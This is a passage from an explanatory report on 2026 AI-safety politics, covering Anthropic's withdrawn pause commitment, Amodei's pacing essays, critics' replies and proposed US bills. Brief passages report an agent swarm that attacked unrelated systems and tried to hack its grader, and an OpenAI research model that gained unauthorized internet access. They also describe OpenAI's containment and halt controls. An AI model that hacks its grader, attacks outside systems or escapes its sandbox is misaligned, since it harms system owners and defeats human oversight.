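If Karnofsky is right, voluntary policies can raise the legal minimum by adding practices that cost companies little, but they will not make a pause mandatory unless politics changes, because a pause is expensive by design. One commenter objected that Karnofsky was treating political support as something no one could influence. The commenter argued that Amodei, after years of making a pause seem unreasonable, could build support by telling the public that one was possible and desirable.

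### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky said that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that he had expected a new kind of document to change a lot. He denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main goal of RSPs. A commenter quoted a report in which Karnofsky had written that companies would delay development "if needed" to get safeguards in place. Karnofsky replied that he had also suggested escape clauses in it for cases where rivals did not cooperate.

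Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but said that other employees had told him something different. He wrote that Anthropic staff had assured him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, often when he complained that it had broken an earlier understanding not to push AI capabilities forward. Some told him that Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He thought such protection was unachievable, but they told him to defer to the company's security experts. In his essay, Karnofsky now agreed with Habryka about the security.

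Most of these conversations were private, but one exchange was in writing. A critic had complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause clause and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". After the rewrite, he said he had only described what the text required and had not claimed it would never change. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Hubinger had also said there was a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause at some point. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about zero.

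Hubinger described the text accurately, and anyone who read the whole policy in 2023 could see that the board could amend it. But the critic had asked what the company would do, so an answer that left out this power was bound to mislead. Mowshowitz found Habryka's version convincing. He thought Anthropic had benefited from the impression its staff gave, which made working there easier to defend to people worried about AI.

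The commenter aysja argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but had chosen careers on the assumption that it would keep its commitment to stop if development became too dangerous. Karnofsky granted that there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised at how few specific examples anyone could give. Ruben Bloom said that Anthropic employees had told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier. When it did, they cited the RSP as the reason to trust it, and Bloom said that this reason was now gone too.

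Eliezer Yudkowsky had never believed in the policy, so he did not feel betrayed. He asked only that people who kept being surprised in the same direction adjust their expectations.

### Admitting it openly

Several critics of the broken promise still thought Anthropic was right to drop it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims and said the company should never have published it. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not to stop because of the RSP. He thought that would be a mistake, since it would look as though the company had restricted itself by accident and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

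Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. He thought breaking a commitment officially showed more integrity than breaking it silently later, and much more than rewriting the policy just before a release. He suspected the company had already been deciding case by case whether its own arguments seemed reasonable. But he thought Anthropic should lose some trust, and that others would find it harder to coordinate with the company in future. He also worried that a company could excuse almost any risk by pointing to a worse competitor.

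GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reached a similar view less angrily. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It mainly feared that other developers would weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic as an excuse, without adding anything in return. Several had weakened theirs by July, though not necessarily because of Anthropic.

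Anthropic's candour in withdrawing the commitment left pause advocates without a written promise to hold it to. But if Karnofsky is right that no leading company would stop alone for long because of such a policy, the promise also falsely implied to officials that a safeguard existed. Opponents of scaling policies had made that complaint since 2023, and the withdrawal removed the grounds for it at Anthropic. Karnofsky thought that one truthful message for regulators was "We can't leave this up to the companies." A commenter wished he had not buried this two-thirds of the way through his essay.

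### Whether safety advocates chose the wrong campaign

Habryka's larger complaint was about people outside the companies who had supported scaling policies. Around 2023, he wrote, those who worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow it down directly and asking companies and governments for conditional promises. He estimated that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and money went to the second plan, including METR and Apollo Research, which built the tests. With Anthropic's withdrawal, he wrote, "If-then commitments are dead", and he urged people to switch to measures that would take effect immediately.

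A commenter who had disagreed with Habryka about RSPs wrote that Habryka's perspective had "aged better than mine", but did not accept all the conclusions he now drew from it. Others disputed his figures, though neither he nor they had measurements. Someone from METR said that only two or three of its current employees had been in full-time technical safety jobs before they joined, and a reader responded with a list of more than a dozen who had already been active in the field. Another commenter thought that METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier. Habryka later lowered to 15–20 per cent his estimate of how much of Anthropic's safety-related work the RSP had determined.

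Karnofsky accepted that some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable, but he thought that events counted even more heavily against movements to "pause now". The political will to slow AI was much weaker than he had hoped. If governments would not accept a halt that depended on evidence of danger, he saw no reason to think they would have accepted one without such evidence. He had seen practically no interest in limiting the size of training runs, whereas SB 53 and the EU code contained significant elements of the RSP approach.

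Habryka replied that political support was about as strong as he had expected, or slightly stronger, because persuading governments takes years. He had never believed that a short pause in 2023 would achieve much in itself. He thought its main value would have been to make later pauses more likely. He would have chosen to halt at roughly the capabilities he expected in early 2027. He also doubted that RSPs would contribute much to future laws.

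The comparison is uneven and favours Karnofsky. By Habryka's estimate, the conditional plan had more people and money behind it, and it asked for things that companies were willing to do. The campaign for a halt was smaller and faced the companies' opposition, so its failure to win a law by 2026 is weak evidence of what it might have achieved with equal support, but Habryka cannot show that more support would have been enough. The evidence against the conditional plan is more direct, because Anthropic tried it and gave it up.

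The researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary commitments to slow down had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but no longer did. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed this view and said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be in 2026.

### Meeting the research threshold

Nine months after the withdrawal, Anthropic reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company revised the definition of this threshold twice in 2026. Under version 3.4 of its scaling policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

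Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain. Two such years make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer that achieves this in one year has doubled its rate of progress. The July revision added that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same.

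In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) followed Anthropic's judgement through the documents for its planned stock market listing. On 2 November the company said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold by itself.

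METR had reviewed the relevant part of the August Risk Report unredacted. Anthropic's public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private figures that it was a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Readers of the public report could not check the forecasts behind the November decision, because Anthropic had removed information that might help its competitors.

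The old policy contained a similar threshold, and Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed it. The match is not exact, because Anthropic reached its November finding by looking ahead rather than by testing one model. Under the new policy, the finding leads to more logging, security research and outside scrutiny. It could also trigger the first promise in Appendix A if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

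The Future of Life Institute had advised Anthropic in July to restore its promise to pause. It now condemned the company for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. By 5 December the pause had lasted less than a week, and it applied to releases, whereas the promise Anthropic withdrew in February had also covered training.

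## June to December 2026: developers propose to slow down

Three months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it asked for a way to pause jointly with its rivals. By December, the heads of several leading companies had backed some kind of slowdown. People who wanted a halt then faced much the same choice as in 2023, because the developers were again offering much less than that.

### An option to pause

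Anthropic made its request on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a report by its in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute. The report is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic did not think this was inevitable, but thought it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

The company used its own data to show how much of the work its models already did. In one test, a model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

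Another experiment tested AI on a safety research problem, how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, if AI can speed up safety research this much, a slowdown that restrained only capabilities research would allow more safety work than its length suggests.

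Anthropic concluded that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), overstated this, since the company wanted the means to pause but did not call for an immediate pause. Anthropic also warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. According to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), it wanted developers to be able to verify each other's compliance and planned to discuss this with officials, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies.

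MIRI had asked for nearly the same thing in 2024, when it proposed an "off-switch". It already had international controls on computing power in mind as the method, whereas Anthropic still wanted to find out what a verification system might look like (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, said Anthropic wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take". Nobody can test whether Anthropic would take the option until it exists. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down* reported his remark, along with a complaint from David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, that the company warned of the end of humanity and then raced ahead. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed the premise that self-improving software would become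 all-powerful, citing the group's own research.

### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He added that Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents.

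His plan had three steps, which could happen in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
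3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

He also explained why he had rejected a pause in 2023. He thought the important question then was what anyone would do with the extra time. The models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he considered the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that one or two more years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

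In 2023, Karnofsky had disagreed about how much researchers could learn from existing models. Habryka valued an early pause mainly as a step toward later ones. He would have halted development at about the capabilities he expected in early 2027, so he and Amodei roughly agree about when extra time is most useful. But Amodei's question leaves out the use of an early pause as practice in coordination, and his second and third steps require coordination that nobody had established.

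Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter on the industry, adds Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to the supporters, and reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed.

OpenAI's proposed slowdown doesn't include enforcement. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that the essay includes no role for government and no waiting period. The proposal resembles a conditional pause for the whole industry, but it doesn't assign anyone to decide when a safeguard has been proven.

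### Principles for a law

Amodei published his second essay on the same day as Altman and Brockman's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier companies based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, test the models. The government can block a release, internal use or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
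- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to give outsiders the access that Anthropic has offered.
- **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

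The last principle resembles a scaling policy run by a regulator. Parekh thought that this principle and the power to block training together came close to a licence to train. The principle would impose on every frontier company something like the conditional pause that Anthropic dropped in February. It is also very similar to the regulation that Hubinger hoped in 2023 would grow out of company policies.

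Yet in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason counts against a pause in democratic countries alone, but not against one that China joins. The others are compatible with a temporary pause, which would delay the benefits without giving them up. Amodei's position is harder to defend on feasibility, because a government able to enforce capability thresholds could also enforce a pause, and a company that could not meet a threshold would already be pausing. His distinction makes most sense if he expects companies to meet the thresholds after fairly short delays.

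His assurance that Anthropic would stop is also weaker than the promise it replaced. It depends on what the company believes about safety in general, and he named no test result that would change that belief.

### What Anthropic did voluntarily

Anthropic also took steps before any law required them. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models, though safety and security staff may use it immediately. It also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

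The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The same day, it announced a pause in releasing new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Parekh notes that Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

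Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, although this doesn't show what the delay will cost.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, studies ways to slow it and wants a pause, published a detailed response. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction and supported his proposals on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators.

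The group also wanted governments to have the power to block models. It expected this power to create many huge problems, because nobody can yet assess the models' risks well enough to avoid contested judgements. But it preferred this to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

The AI Futures Project had two main disagreements with Amodei. He seemed to think that the right choices could make the risk very small without much help from other countries. The AI Futures Project thought that making the risk that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei's figures support part of this objection. He had hoped for an extra year or two, but he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Unless export controls lengthen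 that lead, a purely American slowdown would use it up before gaining the time he wanted.

The other disagreement was about pausing. Lifland set out an order of preference:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. MIRI's draft treaty is one of the models the group suggests.
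3. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

This pause would begin without China, which raises Karnofsky's earlier worry that partial pauses could fall apart by accident. The proposal addresses this worry with a planned exit: development resumes if China refuses to join.

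The group also disagreed with Amodei about how a regulator should set the pace. In September, he had considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for capabilities research. By November, he preferred capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. The AI Futures Project still preferred limits on computing power. Anthropic's inconclusive tests give some support to that choice, since computing power is easier to count and a regulator using thresholds could easily face the same uncertainty.

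Lifland then estimated how much time each of Amodei's measures would gain. These are median results from the group's model of AI progress, and the uncertainty is large:

| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

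The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The estimate for the shorter one assumes that it applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining was estimated to be much less effective, postponing dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low. Research by the company's staff and models continues during the delay, so the company can use the results when pretraining starts.

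Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A six-week delay may take away much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still have almost no effect on when the world has to deal with dangerous AI. How much a company gives up is therefore a poor guide to how much safety improves. Lifland thought the 14-day wait was more useful, partly because it gives the company practice at pacing.

This is an unusually clear example of the second-best argument. The AI Futures Project supported weaker measures, estimated how little they would achieve, and said in the same reply that it wanted a pause. Wasil and other critics had asked supporters of scaling policies to be this candid in 2023. An official who reads the reply could hardly think the group considers Amodei's proposals sufficient.

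### Mowshowitz and the opponents

Zvi Mowshowitz also supported some of the proposals but was more doubtful about the strategy behind them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also agreed that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. He considered liability vital but not enough by itself to make AI safe. He supported three bills Amodei had endorsed that would restrict China's access to chips.

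Mowshowitz objected mainly to Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks very small, which he thought Amodei asserted without much argument. He agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, apart from economic and social ones, but he did not expect this to hold for superintelligence.

He therefore also doubted the "Race to the Top", Amodei's name for the idea that Anthropic improves the whole industry by setting an example. Amodei admits that the example has more influence when Anthropic leads, and that leading accelerates the field. The extra speed may be worth accepting if Anthropic's safety practices are good enough. Mowshowitz thought even its best practices were "woefully inadequate", so rivals would copy both its speed and its safety practices. He also pointed out that Anthropic could set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote.

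Lifland mainly objected that Amodei's measures would not gain enough time. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei expected too much from good management. Both would still accept most of the law.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström did not welcome the offer. After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. After reading Part 2, he changed the 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumed for the sake of argument that a rapid period of self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Lifland's estimate of 2 to 4 weeks is even shorter, and one likely reason is that researchers can keep using the previous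 model during each wait.

Häggström's metaphor is a good argument against slowing down only slightly if nobody knows where the edge is. But it involves only one car, so it doesn't address Amodei's main reason for not stopping, which is that others would continue.

Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, was more concerned about who would set the pace. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf wanted society to stop entrusting him with so much power. Part 2 would partly meet this objection by giving the main decisions to a public agency.

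### Stopping alone

Pause advocates and their allies had spent much of the autumn arguing about whether one company should stop first, a bolder strategy they called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander supported a global pause but criticised SURA in *Against SURA*. Mowshowitz (2026) replied on 2 November, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He thought the two positions differed less in practice than they seemed to.

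The next day, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argued in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the plan. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause does not lead others to stop, the company resumes training.

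Irving also disputed that it must be easier to persuade a company to promise a pause if others pause than to persuade it to pause now. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which he thought companies seldom do. What remains of Anthropic's promise to delay has this weakness. In Irving's plan, the company stops first and then sees whether anyone follows, but it would probably still have to judge whether a rival had really stopped or only said so.

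By then, OpenAI had shown that a company can halt important work for a short time. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It made a broader halt from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

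*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) described the changes the company had made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

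The September halt resembled a conditional pause in that a danger appeared and OpenAI stopped while its safeguards were inadequate. But an incident prompted the halt, whereas scaling policies rely mainly on tests to detect danger before anything goes wrong. It also lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI disclosed it after it was over, so other companies had no chance to respond by stopping too. It therefore lacked the public signal that matters most in Irving's plan. The halt weakens any claim that a company in the race cannot stop at all, but it provides little evidence about whether one could stop for months.

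Staff can also try to slow a company by leaving it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who cared about safety to quit. Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander offers some support for this, since he thought it obvious that people who quit leading companies and raise the alarm have an effect.

Amodei's account of the Race to the Top includes a case for joining and staying. He wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had come because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his account, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz liked the effect but suspected that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits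 care about it.

Bengio and Amodei thus both treat skilled staff as a source of pressure on companies, but resigning and choosing an employer have different effects. Candidates who choose Anthropic over a rival may lead the rival to improve its practices, but they also strengthen a company that is racing. People who leave altogether stop contributing to the race, but can no longer object to decisions from inside. The choice between staying and leaving depends partly on whether the company listens to them, which outsiders usually cannot judge.

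### The same choice in Congress

Some politicians responded to Amodei's first essay by asking for more than it proposed. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported on the day the essay appeared that lawmakers wanted liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

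*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argued that the list of traits would make the ban cover systems already in use. People who think present systems are close to being dangerous may see this breadth as a strength, but it makes the bill much harder to pass. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress.

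Anthropic had been privately circulating a much weaker bill. Politico published it on 16 October, and safety advocates objected that it did less than the main bill already before Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more than that bill contained:

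| | Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need no licence | Work for the government or hold its licence |
| Blocking a model | The government must show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | The government may act against an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

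On all three points, Amodei had moved toward the critics. Their objections may have contributed, but so may the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress and made stricter legislation more likely. Amodei called the principles in his essay an early outline, and a company that supports them in general can still lobby for a bill with weak definitions of a threshold or an unacceptable risk.

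Advocates who supported the principles could therefore help to pass a law with a real power to stop training, but that power might never be used. Holding out for the Sanders and Casar bill avoids the risk of endorsing such a law but may leave them with no federal law. Self-improving AI offers the most room for agreement. Casar wants to ban it, while Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors without human intervention, and would require a waiting period first. They disagree about how much AI may contribute to its own development before legal restrictions apply, and a bill would have to define that limit. President Trump would also have to sign any bill that Congress passed.
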